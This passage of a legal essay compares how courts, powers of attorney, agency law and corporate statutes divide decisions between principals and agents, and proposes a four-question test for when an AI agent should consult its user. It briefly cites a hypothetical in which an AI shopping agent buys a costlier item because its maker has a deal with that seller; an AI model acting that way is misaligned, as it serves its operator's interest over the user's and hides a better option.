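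Harlan's opinion in *Brookhart* suggests another reply, which is to measure how much of the trial a choice gives up. Hamilton lists what a defendant loses by pleading guilty: the trial, an appeal on the merits, the privilege against self-incrimination, and the prosecution's duty to prove its case. A lawyer who decides not to question one witness gives up far less. This measure ranks rights more objectively than Scalia allowed for. It works well for the guilty plea but badly for testifying, because a defendant who takes the stand still gets the rest of the trial.

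The majority could also say that judges don't need a formula because the list is easy to apply. The same four decisions have been on the U.S. Supreme Court's list since at least 1983, and lawyers know what they are. But the majority would then concede much of Scalia's argument. If only the list determines which rights are fundamental, then judges have prescribed it, and the remaining dispute is whether judges or lawmakers should prescribe it.

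### Rights on both sides of the table

The next table shows what each of the ten test decisions can give up, and where the right comes from.

| Decision | Who decides | What gives up a right | Main source of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Client | Accepting an offer ends the claim or the defence | Ordinary civil law |
| Pleading | Client | Pleading guilty gives up the trial | Constitution |
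| Waiving a jury | Client | Choosing a judge gives up the jury | Constitution |
| Testifying | Client | Testifying gives up silence, and silence gives up testifying | Constitution |
| Appealing | Client | Not appealing gives up the review | Statutes |
| Agreeing a trial date | Lawyer | Accepting a late date gives up the deadline | Interstate agreement, in *Hill* |
| Objecting to evidence | Lawyer | Staying quiet gives up the objection | Sometimes the Constitution |
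| Accepting a magistrate judge for jury selection | Lawyer | Accepting gives up a judge with life tenure | Statute, and perhaps the Constitution |
| Choosing witnesses | Lawyer | Leaving someone out gives up their testimony | Constitution |
| Choosing arguments on appeal | Lawyer | Dropping an argument gives up that claim | Depends on the argument |

All five of the lawyer's decisions can give up a right, so giving up a right doesn't distinguish the client's decisions. Giving up a constitutional right doesn't distinguish them either. The Sixth Amendment gives people accused of crimes the rights to a jury, to confront witnesses, to compel witnesses to attend and to have a lawyer. The client decides whether to have a jury and a lawyer, while the lawyer generally decides which witnesses to question and call.

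Judges have not entirely agreed on whether a lawyer can waive a defendant's right to confront witnesses. Metzger cites rulings from several federal appeals courts that let lawyers do so. One of those courts allowed it only if the client did not object and the waiver was a legitimate tactic, and another court required the defendant's consent.

The principle also fails for choices that give up no legal right. A defendant who turns down a plea bargain keeps every trial right, but Hamilton notes that a lawyer cannot reject an offer without the client's consent. A lawyer also cannot decide alone to pursue an appeal. If lawyers needed consent only when the client would lose a right, they could make both choices alone.

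Testifying raises a different difficulty because defendants have both a Fifth Amendment right to silence and a right to testify, so they give up one either way. According to Criminal Legal News' *Connecticut Supreme Court Announces Trial Courts, Prospectively, Must Canvass Defendants*, Connecticut's highest court told trial judges to question defendants who want to waive the right to testify, to make sure they understand the choice. A lawyer who has not yet heard from the client can safely keep the jury, but a rule against giving up rights provides no similar default for testimony.

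Appeals also fit Hamilton's account poorly. In *Jones v. Barnes*, the opinion that put the appeal on the client's list, the justices noted that the Constitution does not guarantee one. A defendant can also lose the chance to appeal without knowingly giving it up. Hamilton reports that a lawyer who fails to file an appeal without the client's consent has not automatically done deficient work. The lawyer must discuss an appeal if a rational defendant would want one or if the client has shown interest, but otherwise the deadline may pass without a discussion.

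Settlement is the clearest counterexample because its place on the list doesn't come from the Constitution. The cases about fundamental rights concern criminal defendants, whereas Rule 1.2(a) lets clients in civil disputes decide whether to settle. Accepting a settlement does give up a claim, as a supporter of the waiver principle could point out, but the client also decides whether to refuse one, and refusing gives up only the offer.

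### Protection from lawyers, but not from officials

In *The Myth of Fundamental Decisions* (2023), criminal defence lawyer Michael Cicchini questions how fundamental these decisions are in practice. He finds it absurd that the law guards them closely against the defendant's own lawyer but leaves them open to interference by prosecutors and judges. Prosecutors can induce a guilty plea with promises that turn out to be illusory, and they can block a jury waiver without giving a reason. Judges and prosecutors can't stop defendants from testifying, but they often tell jurors to disregard the testimony because a defendant has a motive to lie.

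His claim that the law offers no protection from officials seems too strong, since a judge can refuse a guilty plea that is not voluntary and informed. The limit on jury waivers also has a reason. Hamilton explains that trial judges can impose extra conditions to make sure that justice is done. But the criticism still counts against the waiver principle. If these decisions belonged to defendants because the rights were so important, one would expect the rules to restrain prosecutors at least as firmly as defence lawyers. The list makes more sense as a division of authority between a principal and an agent, which is also what makes it relevant to AI agents.

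*The Myth of Autonomy Rights* goes further and argues that these rights may occasionally help wealthy defendants but are hollow for poor ones, who make up most of the people charged with crimes. Brookhart's waiver of a jury is an uncomfortable example. He told the judge he wanted to be tried by him because he had spent eighteen months in the county jail and couldn't stand it any longer. The U.S. Supreme Court examined his plea carefully but treated his jury waiver as express and did not question it.

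### Can only an enacted list draw the line?

Trial deadlines offer some support for Scalia's view that lawmakers have to draw the line. The lawyer in *Hill* waived the time limit in the interstate agreement with one short sentence. The Speedy Trial Act of 1974 sets separate limits for federal trials, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in Zedner's case that a defendant may not simply waive them, according to the Federalist Society's summary. The Act allows delays for listed reasons, including the defendant's need for time to prepare. The two rights are much alike, so their importance can hardly explain why a lawyer could give up one while even the defendant couldn't freely give up the other, and the difference comes from what the lawmakers wrote.

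Scalia's view settles who should write the list, but a legislature still needs a reason to put settlements on it and leave trial dates off. As a judge, Scalia doubted that he had the authority to make that choice. A company designing an AI agent has to choose when the agent will stop and ask, because no legislature has enacted a list for most of what agents do.

"Ask before giving up a legal right" would be a poor rule for such a company. Even routine purchases can involve terms that give up rights, sometimes the right to a jury, so an agent following it would interrupt its user constantly. The agent could also reject a good offer without asking, because a rejection gives up no right. Scalia's remark about objections applies more easily to agents. A user who tells an agent not to accept a price has withdrawn its authority to accept, however good the agent is at bargaining.

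## Are they reserved because they depend on the client's own aims?

The fourth explanation for the list is that the law reserves decisions for the client when they depend on what the client wants, which only the client can say. Other decisions mostly need a forecast, such as which witness a jury will believe, and experience improves forecasts. A lawyer may be able to tell a defendant that a trial offers a one-in-five chance of acquittal, but the lawyer cannot learn from legal training how much the defendant values that chance.

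Rule 1.2(a) supports this explanation by letting the client decide the objectives of the case. So does the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana*, in which a lawyer tried to save his client's life by a method the client had forbidden.

### The admission that McCoy refused to make

On May 5, 2008, in a house in Bossier City, Louisiana, a gunman killed the mother, stepfather and son of Robert McCoy's estranged wife. Police arrested McCoy in Idaho several days later, and Louisiana charged him with first-degree murder and sought the death penalty. McCoy pleaded not guilty. He insisted that he had been outside Louisiana (the ABA Journal reports that he said Houston) and that corrupt police had killed the family when a drug deal went wrong.

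The evidence against McCoy was very strong. His mother-in-law screamed his first name on an emergency call moments before a gunshot. Officers chased a man who fitted McCoy's description. The man abandoned McCoy's car, leaving behind the mother-in-law's phone and a receipt for the type of ammunition that killed the victims. When police caught McCoy, he had the murder weapon.

Larry English, a lawyer whom McCoy's parents had hired, concluded that he could save McCoy's life only by keeping the jurors' trust. He planned to admit the killings, argue that McCoy's mental state ruled out the intent that first-degree murder requires, and later ask for mercy. When English told him the plan two weeks before the trial, McCoy was furious and told him not to do it. McCoy then tried to dismiss English, but two days before the trial the judge refused and told English that the trial decisions were his to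 make.

English told the jury that his client, McCoy, had "committed three murders". McCoy protested to the judge, out of the jury's hearing, that English was selling him out, and later testified that he was innocent. The jury returned three death verdicts. Louisiana's highest court let the result stand because English had reasonably believed that admitting the killings gave McCoy the best chance of avoiding execution.

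The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, accepted that English had a reasonable plan for avoiding a death sentence, but said a client might not share that objective. A defendant might care above all about not admitting that he killed members of his family. Or he might see no value in a life spent behind bars, and would rather gamble on an acquittal even if it was very unlikely and losing meant execution. Ginsburg compared insisting on innocence to refusing to plead guilty against overwhelming evidence and to refusing a lawyer's help. She called these "choices about what the client's objectives in fact are", which a lawyer may not override.

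A short calculation with invented numbers shows what each of them knows. Score death as 0 and acquittal as 1, and let v be the value that the client places on life in prison. Let a be the chance of acquittal if the lawyer contests the killings, and s the chance that the jury spares the client if the lawyer admits them. Assume, for simplicity, that a contested trial ends in either acquittal or death. Contesting is then worth a, while admitting is worth sv, so the client should contest when

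v < a / s.

If a is 1% and s is 40%, the choice changes when v is 0.025. A client who values life in prison at more than a fortieth of an acquittal should let the lawyer admit the killings. The client may also be ashamed to make the admission. If v is 0.5, admitting is worth 0.2 before counting shame, so contesting is better only if the client puts the shame at more than 0.19. English could estimate a and s far better than McCoy could, but he could not have learned from experience how McCoy valued prison or shame.

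The majority mentioned shame and hopelessness only as possible reasons for a client to refuse to concede guilt. McCoy himself seems to have disagreed with English mainly about the facts. According to Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, McCoy believed in a conspiracy that stretched from Louisiana to Idaho and included English and the trial judge. He may have greatly overestimated his chance of acquittal. But a court-appointed commission had found him competent to stand trial, and the majority did not make his right depend on why he refused. When a client expressly says he wants to maintain his innocence, the lawyer must follow that objective, even if it rests on a mistaken prediction.

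English would have kept most of his authority under this ruling. He could have explained to McCoy why an admission was wiser, and then focused at trial on McCoy's mental state without telling the jury that McCoy fired the gun. Ginsburg also left lawyers to choose which objections, witnesses and arguments to use.

### Why McCoy did not have to prove harm

A defendant who complains about a lawyer's mistakes normally has to show that the work fell below a reasonable standard and that there is a reasonable probability the trial would have ended differently without the mistakes. McCoy could hardly have shown the second, given the evidence. The majority did not apply the test because his case was about the client's autonomy, not the lawyer's competence. Ginsburg wrote that the violation was complete once the trial judge let English take over a decision that belonged to McCoy.

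The majority therefore classed the error as structural and ordered a new trial. Ginsburg gave two reasons. First, the right protects a defendant's freedom to choose how to defend his own liberty, whether or not his choice leads to a more accurate verdict. Second, nobody can measure the effect of such an admission, because a lawyer who concedes his client's guilt will almost certainly sway the jury.

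The point about freedom fits the aims view well. Asking whether McCoy would have received a better verdict assumes that he most wanted a better verdict. A harm test would also make the right nearly useless to the people most likely to need it, defendants who insist they are innocent despite overwhelming evidence. The point about measurement is weaker in McCoy's case, because the evidence would probably have convicted him whatever English had said. Alito also complained that the majority had settled the question without waiting for Louisiana's highest court to consider it.

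### When the client says nothing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Nixon* (2004) also concerned a lawyer who conceded guilt in a capital case, but the client did not object until after the trial. Nixon had described to the police how he kidnapped and killed his victim. His public defender, Corin, entered a not guilty plea and questioned all the state's potential witnesses, then offered a guilty plea in return for a life sentence. When prosecutors insisted on the death penalty, Corin decided to concede Nixon's guilt at trial. The New York Times reported that he tried three times to discuss the strategy with Nixon, who neither gave nor withheld his consent.

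The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Corin did not need Nixon's explicit consent. According to Oyez (2004), an online archive of the Court's cases, the justices faulted Florida's highest court for presuming that Corin's work was deficient and had harmed Nixon. Ginsburg wrote this opinion too, and in *McCoy* she explained that the cases differed because Nixon had never stated an objective for Corin to override.

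So a client has a veto over his lawyer's admission of guilt, which is less control than he has over his plea. When Nixon stayed silent, Corin could tell the jury that Nixon was guilty, though he could not have pleaded guilty on his behalf. The aims view doesn't readily explain this, because Nixon's silence did not reveal what he wanted. The ruling is easier to defend on practical grounds, since Corin had explained his plan, the trial was going ahead, and he had to say something to the jury. An AI agent, by contrast, can often wait when its user doesn't answer a question.

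The *McCoy* majority quoted Scalia's remark from *Gonzalez* about clients who object, but it left *Jones v. Barnes* in place, even though the lawyer there had gone against his client's express wishes.

### Which arguments to raise on appeal

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. Barnes*, a New York jury had convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault. Barnes sent his appointed lawyer, Michael Melinger, a list of claims he wanted to raise on appeal. Melinger rejected most of them, sent Barnes seven arguments he was considering and asked for his views. Melinger then argued three of the seven, including two that Barnes had suggested, and also gave the judges Barnes's own written argument.

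After Barnes lost, a federal appeals court held that Melinger should have argued every point Barnes insisted on, unless it was frivolous. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that skilled lawyers drop their weaker arguments because these distract judges from the stronger ones. Courts also limit the length of written arguments and, at the time, often allowed as little as 15 minutes for spoken ones.

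The aims view fits this result if Barnes and Melinger both wanted only to overturn the conviction. In that case, they disagreed only about which arguments would work, and Melinger knew more about that.

Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, did not think judges could assume this. He agreed that a client who most wants to stay out of prison should let the lawyer pick the two or three best arguments. But a client may want to argue his innocence even if another argument is more likely to succeed, insist on a point for political reasons, or protect somebody else. Brennan relied on the Sixth Amendment's promise of "assistance", which he took to mean help with choices that belong to the client. He wrote that a defence lawyer should above all be "the instrument and defender of the client's autonomy and dignity".

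Brennan also answered the worry about interrupting lawyers. He argued that lawyers must make many trial decisions within minutes or seconds, but have time to discuss the arguments for an appeal. He trusted lawyers less than Burger did, because a lawyer may want judges and prosecutors to think well of him, and a flat fee gives him a reason to finish quickly. Justice Harry Blackmun took a position between the two, that a lawyer ought to raise the arguments the client insists on but the Constitution doesn't require it.

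Brennan's argument goes further than the aims view. On that view, clients have the last word because they may want unusual things, so Barnes should get his way only if he wanted something unusual. Brennan would have let a client overrule his lawyer even through poor judgment, since the Constitution "does not require clients to be wise", unless the choice would make the lawyer violate his conscience, the law or his duties to the court. On this principle, the defendant owns his defence and may run it badly. Ownership seems to cover the choice of witnesses too, which a lawyer usually has time to discuss, so the principle would move much of the lawyer's list to the client.

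### Wishes that could change the answer

For each of the ten test decisions, the table gives an example of a wish that could lead a sensible client to reject the choice most likely to win. Brennan supplied the examples for arguments on appeal, and the others are illustrations.

| Decision | Who decides | A wish that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | Client | To have a judge state publicly who was right |
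| Pleading | Client | Never to admit the act |
| Waiving a jury | Client | To have ordinary citizens decide |
| Testifying | Client | To tell the story in person |
| Appealing | Client | To be done with the case |
| Agreeing a trial date | Lawyer | To end the wait, especially in jail |
| Objecting to evidence | Lawyer | To let the jury hear everything |
| Accepting a magistrate judge for jury selection | Lawyer | Few obvious examples |
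| Choosing witnesses | Lawyer | To keep a friend out of court |
| Choosing arguments on appeal | Lawyer | To argue innocence, or make a political point |

The view works best for settling and pleading, where the client has to weigh money, time, risk and shame against each other. It also explains why lawyers can accept a magistrate judge for a client, since few clients would want one for any reason other than winning.

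The choice between a judge and a jury fits this explanation badly. A defendant usually wants the same outcome from either, and a lawyer who knows the local judge can better predict which is more likely to acquit. Some defendants care about having ordinary citizens judge them, but the law gives this decision to every defendant, including those who only want the best odds. The Congressional Research Service (2018), which prepares analysis for the U.S. Congress, summarised *McCoy* as treating every decision reserved for the client, including the jury waiver, as a choice of objective. Ginsburg wrote this only about refusing to plead guilty, refusing a lawyer and maintaining innocence.

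Even refusing a lawyer is an awkward example for the aims view, because a defendant who represents himself may want an acquittal as much as anyone and has chosen a worse way to get it. The justices have defended the right to self-representation out of respect for the individual, which is closer to Brennan's principle.

The view also has trouble explaining some decisions that the law leaves to lawyers. Suppose a defendant's sister testifies against him, and his lawyer could discredit her by asking about an old addiction. The defendant might accept a greater risk of prison to spare her. The lawyer can use legal skill to estimate how much the questions would help, but not how much her humiliation matters to the defendant. Yet Alito listed the cross-examination of witnesses among the decisions that a lawyer may make alone. In *Taylor*, the majority likewise held that clients are bound by a lawyer's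 decision not to question a witness.

Under the comment to Rule 1.2, lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and harm to others, so a client's values matter even in the choice of means. That deference is only a custom, but an older ABA code, which Brennan quoted, left to the client any decision to give up a lawful objective or method for non-legal reasons.

The same thing can happen when someone asks an AI agent to get a refund from a small shop. Threatening the owner with bad reviews may well be the most effective method, but the user may be appalled by it. Asking for a refund doesn't settle how much harm to the owner the user would accept.

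### Conceding part of the charge

Alito thought the majority in *McCoy* had misdescribed what English did. Of the elements of first-degree murder, the separate facts the prosecution must prove, English admitted the killing and denied the intent. Alito compared two speeches a lawyer in English's position might make, one arguing only that the client lacked the intent and the other adding that the client shot the victims. McCoy's new lawyer accepted that the first speech would have been lawful. Alito thought a jury would take the same message from both, and he doubted that such a small difference could justify a new trial.

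Alito then raised a more ordinary example, a defendant charged with the federal crime of possessing a gun after a felony conviction. The prosecution offers to accept a bare statement that he has such a conviction, but will otherwise show the jury his record of several violent felonies. Alito asked whether the lawyer must dispute the convictions if the client insists on it for frivolous reasons. He also asked whether a lawyer may concede a lesser crime, such as manslaughter, when the evidence of murder is strong. He would have left these questions for another case.

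Ginsburg replied that McCoy and English disagreed about the fundamental objective, not about the "strategic" question of whether to concede an element. McCoy's objective was to maintain that he did not kill his family. But whether he killed them is an element of the crime. If denying that fact can be a client's objective, denying other elements can be too, at least when the client cares enough about them.

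Lower courts have had to decide how broadly this applies. The leading narrow reading is *United States v. Rosemond* (2020), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. James Rosemond ran a music management company that was in a violent feud with a rival. Men from the rival group, including Lowell Fletcher, had assaulted Rosemond's 14-year-old son, and in 2009 one of Rosemond's associates shot Fletcher dead. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with murder-for-hire.

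At Rosemond's third trial, his lawyer, David Touger, told the jury that Rosemond had paid for the shooting but that nobody had proved he wanted Fletcher killed. After the jury convicted him, Rosemond said he had opposed this plan because he saw it as admitting to an "immoral and shameful act". He had wanted Touger to say that Rosemond paid only to have Fletcher brought to him. He hadn't told the judge about his objection because he believed his lawyer had the final word on tactics.

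The Second Circuit rejected his appeal. The judges reasoned that he and Touger both wanted an acquittal, and that *McCoy* lets a client forbid only an admission that he is guilty of the charged crime. Conceding one element while denying guilt was therefore trial strategy. They doubted that shame was his real concern, since he was willing to admit to a kidnapping and had a violent history. But they acknowledged that he might have had a better argument if he had refused to admit any crime.

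A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *United States v. Rosemond*, criticises this reasoning. It argues that a client can be as ashamed of an uncharged crime as of a charged one, and that most people would not call themselves innocent after admitting that they had paid for a shooting. The comment also shares Scalia's doubt that calling a decision tactical settles who should make it. The Second Circuit had cited decisions from three other federal appeals courts in support, which the comment considers irrelevant. In one of them, for instance, the lawyer and client had not disagreed.

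Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had already taken a broader view in *United States v. Read* (2019), which the comment describes. Read, on trial for assault, wanted to claim that demons had possessed him, but his lawyer argued insanity over his repeated objections. The judges held that a lawyer cannot impose an insanity defence, partly because of its stigma and partly because a client may sincerely believe that he is sane. That ruling fits the aims view better than *Rosemond* does. The two cases may still differ, since an insanity defence can lead to confinement in a mental institution, whereas Touger's concession aimed at an ordinary acquittal.

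Judges have a reason to keep the *McCoy* right narrow. A violation brings a new trial without proof of harm, so a broad right could let many convicted defendants get new trials because they had disagreed with their lawyers. The trial judge in Rosemond's case feared "endless post-conviction litigation". An AI agent's designer doesn't have to protect verdicts, so this concern is no reason to let an agent override a user who objects.

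### How much more should clients control?

Several scholars would reserve many more decisions for clients than the current list does. In *Understanding Lawyers' Ethics* (2016), Monroe Freedman and Abbe Smith would leave most choices to the accused because the day in court belongs to the person on trial, not the lawyer. They add that people who control their own cases are more likely to think they received justice, whatever the verdict. Erica Hashimoto's *Resurrecting Autonomy* (2010), which Ginsburg cited in *McCoy*, argues that defendants' aims differ, and that some may care more about even a remote chance of acquittal than about the difference between a life sentence and a death sentence.

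Christopher Johnson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Law's Hard Choice* (2004). He argues that lawyers are generally better at presenting a defence, so leaving almost every decision to them does the least damage. His argument is strong when lawyer and client want the same result, as they usually do when choosing objections, but much weaker when a defendant would rather risk prison than watch his lawyer humiliate his sister.

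## Does one principle cover them all, and does it hold outside the courtroom?

Each of the four principles explains some of the client's decisions, but none gets every decision right. The next table compares them across all ten test decisions. "Right" means that, in the ordinary case, the principle assigns the decision to the person who actually makes it. "Wrong" means it assigns the decision to the other person. "Mixed" means the answer depends on the case or on the option chosen. For example, accepting a settlement gives up a right, but refusing one does not.

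| Decision | Who decides | Stakes | Finality | Waiver | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Client | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Right |
| Pleading | Client | Right | Mixed | Mixed | Right |
| Waiving a jury | Client | Mixed | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Testifying | Client | Mixed | Right | Right | Mixed |
| Appealing | Client | Mixed | Right | Mixed | Right |
| Agreeing a trial date | Lawyer | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed |
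| Objecting to evidence | Lawyer | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Accepting a magistrate judge for jury selection | Lawyer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Choosing witnesses | Lawyer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed |
| Choosing arguments on appeal | Lawyer | Mixed | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed |

These ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by one step. If a mixed entry counts as half a point, the aims principle scores 7 out of 10, stakes 5.5, finality 5 and waiver 3.5. A rule that gave every decision to the client would score 5. The waiver principle scores lower because it gets all five of the lawyer's decisions wrong and misses some of the client's.

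The stakes principle clearly fails only once, but seven of its entries are mixed. The law assigns decisions by type, but how much a decision matters varies from case to case. The aims principle is therefore the best single explanation, although it clearly fails to explain the jury waiver.

A combined rule does better. Under it, a decision belongs to the client if it depends on the client's aims or gives up a whole procedure, not just a piece of one. The second half, a version of Harlan's measure from *Brookhart*, puts the jury waiver back with the client. It also fits the pairs about juries and appeals, where the client decides whether to have the procedure and the lawyer settles a detail of it. And it explains why the consent rules differ for misdemeanor trials and jury selection before a magistrate judge.

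The rule leaves some cases unexplained. Hill's lawyer gave up an entire deadline, and with it the chance to have the charges dismissed permanently. The rule would also give the client the decision about questioning his sister, which the law leaves to the lawyer. Defendants decide whether to testify, even though one witness is only part of a trial and many defendants want nothing from their testimony except an acquittal. This is probably because nobody else can give that evidence.

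The rule may also have been fitted to the examples, since a rule with two parts and an elastic word like "whole" can be made to match ten cases fairly easily. Other kinds of delegation are a better test because other people designed them for other purposes.

### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for her, often in case illness leaves her unable to manage her own money. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), which writes model statutes for states to adopt, drafted the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). It covers decisions about property and leaves health care to other laws.

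Under the Act, a principal can grant general authority over subjects such as land, bank accounts or lawsuits by initialling a line on a standard form, or grant all of the subjects at once. For a short list of acts, the agent needs an express grant. Even a document that authorises the agent to do everything the principal could do does not cover them. The list includes:

- making gifts
- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime
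- changing who takes property by survivorship, or who is the beneficiary of, say, an insurance policy
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's pension
- passing the agent's authority to somebody else
- using powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for instance as a trustee

States may add refusing property that would otherwise go to the principal. The principal initials each of these acts separately on the form, below a warning that they could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it when she dies. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* is one enacted version.

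The drafters' reason was that these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. The stakes principle doesn't fully explain why they need express authority, because an agent with only general authority may sell or mortgage the principal's house, liquidate her business or act for her in a bankruptcy, and any of these could cost her far more than a modest gift. Size does matter to some extent, because even an agent with express power to make gifts may normally give each person no more than the yearly amount that federal law exempts from gift tax.

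The aims principle explains the list better. An agent who sells a house can look for the best price, which nearly every owner wants, but can't tell from skill at managing property who should receive the owner's money. The Act's rules on family support also fit this principle. An agent with general authority over family maintenance may pay for the education of the principal's children, support people whom the principal has customarily supported, and continue her contributions to a church or club. These payments don't require the express power to make gifts, even when tax law treats them as gifts. The principal's habits have already shown what she wants, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

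The drafters also had dishonest agents in mind. NCCUSL wanted banks and others to accept powers of attorney without investigating the agent, and it treated the express-grant list as one of the safeguards offered in return. Gifts are an obvious way for an agent to steal the principal's money, so even an agent with the power to make gifts may not give her property to himself or his dependants unless the document allows it or he is her ancestor, spouse or descendant.

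None of the four principles accounts for the agent's own conflicts of interest. These matter for AI agents too, as *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) shows with a hypothetical purchase. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Skill and the user's aims both favour the lower price, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

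A lawyer must leave every settlement to the client, but someone who holds general authority over claims and litigation under a power of attorney may settle them. This is partly because a principal who has lost the capacity to manage her affairs may be unable to decide whether to settle. But the holder may hire a lawyer, and then the holder tells that lawyer whether to settle. So the law withholds the decision from the lawyer but not from every delegate. By initialling the line for claims and litigation, the principal handed over this type of decision, which a client does not do merely by hiring a lawyer to bring a claim.

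### Acts that only the principal can perform

A principal cannot delegate some acts, whatever she signs. Under a rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, reprinted by Open Casebook, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's. The rule contains no list of these acts and no reason why they can't be delegated. The standard examples in American law are voting in a public election and making a will.

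The prohibition concerns the decision more than the physical act. In its comments on signing a power of attorney, NCCUSL describes the test for wills in the Uniform Probate Code, another model statute. Someone else may sign a person's will at her direction and in her conscious presence, usually within her sight or hearing.

Voting and making a will both support the aims principle, because there is no expert answer to whom a person should vote for or leave her house to. They don't support finality very well, since a person can revoke a will any time before she dies, if she is still competent.

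But the aims principle explains only why an agent should not decide alone, not why the principal cannot authorise the agent to decide. With an express grant, an agent may create a trust or change a beneficiary, and either can determine who gets the property at death, as a will does. The rule against an agent making a will probably has more to do with proof, because when a court reads a will, the person who made it is no longer there to say whether it reflects her wishes. The ban on delegated voting also protects other people, because a market in delegated votes would harm every voter. A designer of AI agents can take from this that approval is sometimes not enough and the person must act herself. Testimony is another example, because a lawyer who repeated the defendant's story to the jury would not be giving evidence.

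### Acts that the task did not imply

Most agents have no list of forbidden acts and must work out their limits from the job. A second Open Casebook page quotes a section of the Restatement that allows an agent to do what the principal has designated or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In the page's example, someone instructed to fix a set of brakes could plausibly order the parts, but not open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology.

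Riedl and Desai use the example of sending a document by overnight mail. If the principal doesn't name a courier, the agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the $50 difference. Riedl and Desai see the same problem in computer science, where nobody can write down every constraint on a system's behaviour in advance.

This approach gives business managers a lot of freedom. According to the textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a manager can buy goods, hire and fire employees, sell stock and pay debts, but needs express permission for extraordinary steps such as selling part of the business or starting a new one.

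The reason is that an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. An owner who hires someone to run a shop has given no sign that she wants to sell it. This principle is about the scope of the task, and none of the four principles is quite the same. High stakes matter here mainly as evidence, because the more an act would change the owner's life, the less likely she meant to include it in an ordinary job.

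Whether an act is extraordinary also depends on the wording of the delegation. An agent under a power of attorney may sell the principal's business if the principal has initialled the line for operating a business. The scope of the agent's authority can also shrink without the principal saying anything. According to the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when new circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

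### Mergers and dissolutions

A company's directors do not ask its shareholders to approve prices, hiring or new factories. But under Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many large American companies, directors generally need a shareholder vote to merge the company into another or to dissolve it. The usual justification is that a merger or dissolution changes or ends the shareholders' investment, whereas a new factory is part of running the company. Directors are not the shareholders' agents in the strict legal sense, so this is a comparison of function, like the one between a lawyer and an AI agent.

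This supports the idea of scope, together with finality. It gives the stakes principle less support than one might expect, because directors can often borrow enormous sums or buy a rival for cash without asking the shareholders. The aims principle fits poorly, because most shareholders want the same thing, more money, and the directors usually know better what the company is worth. If the only reserved decisions were those that depend on the principal's particular wishes, directors could decide on mergers alone. Loyalty is also a concern, as with gifts under a power of attorney, since directors can lose their positions in a merger or be paid handsomely for leaving.

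Unlike a vote in a public election, a shareholder's vote is not personal. Shareholders routinely appoint a proxy to vote for them, and the Restatement recognises that a proxy can be irrevocable if it complies with the relevant statutes. The merger vote, like the client's decision on settlement, is withheld from the people who manage the matter, but the shareholder may give it to someone else.

### Four questions

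These delegations confirm part of what the courtroom list suggested. The principal's aims matter in most of them, and finality matters mainly in combination with something else. The value of the legal right explains little. Scope, which the four principles left out, comes up repeatedly. A working test for whether an agent should ask its principal could therefore consist of four questions. The test is drawn from the materials above, and no court or legislature has adopted it.

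1. Does the answer depend on the principal's aims more than on skill?
2. Does the act bind her person, rights or name in a way that is costly to undo?
3. Does the act go beyond what the task implied?
4. Has she already authorised this kind of act?

The agent should ask the user first when a decision both depends on her aims and would be hard to undo, or when the act goes beyond the task. It can go ahead without asking if she has already authorised this kind of act.

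The formula for when to ask, qL > d(1 − q)G, explains why a decision must both depend on her aims and be hard to undo to justify asking. If it depends on her aims, q is large because the agent may well guess wrong about what she wants. If it is hard to undo, L is large. Because the formula multiplies the two, the agent has no reason to interrupt her over a strong preference about something trivial, such as the colour of a folder, or over a purely technical choice that is hard to undo but that it is competent to make.

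q is also large when an act goes beyond the task, because the agent has little evidence that she wants it. The agent can usually put off such an act while it waits for an answer, so the delay does little harm. Earlier authorisation lowers q towards zero.

One way to apply the question about aims is to imagine two equally skilled agents with the same information. If they would disagree only because they had guessed differently about what the principal wants, the decision is hers. The question about binding her covers her reputation as well as her money, because a statement made on her behalf can shame her or commit her to a position, such as the admission that McCoy refused to let his lawyer make.

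Whether she authorised the act depends on how specific she was. Under the power of attorney statute, "everything I could do" is not permission to make gifts. The Restatement has a similar rule for consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty. The principal must know the material facts, and her consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that the parties could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

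The following table applies the test to seven of the acts discussed so far.

| Act | Turns on aims? | Costly to undo? | Beyond the task? | Already authorised? | Result of the test | The law's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer accepts a settlement | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ask | Client decides |
| Lawyer waives the jury | Usually no | Yes | No | No | Go ahead | Client decides |
| Lawyer humiliates the client's sister on the stand | Yes | Yes | No | No | Ask | Lawyer decides |
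| Agent with "all powers" makes a gift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Ask | Express grant needed |
| Agent with authority over land sells the house | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Go ahead | Agent may sell |
| Manager sells a branch of the business | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Ask | Express permission needed |
| Directors agree to a merger | Usually no | Yes | Yes | No | Ask | Shareholders vote |

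The test departs from the law in two rows. It doesn't reserve the jury waiver for the client, and the only fix is to argue that anyone who hires a defence lawyer expects a jury unless told otherwise. With the sister, it reserves more for the client than courts do. That is easier to defend for an AI agent than for a trial lawyer, because an AI agent is rarely in front of a jury when the question comes up, but it means more interruptions.

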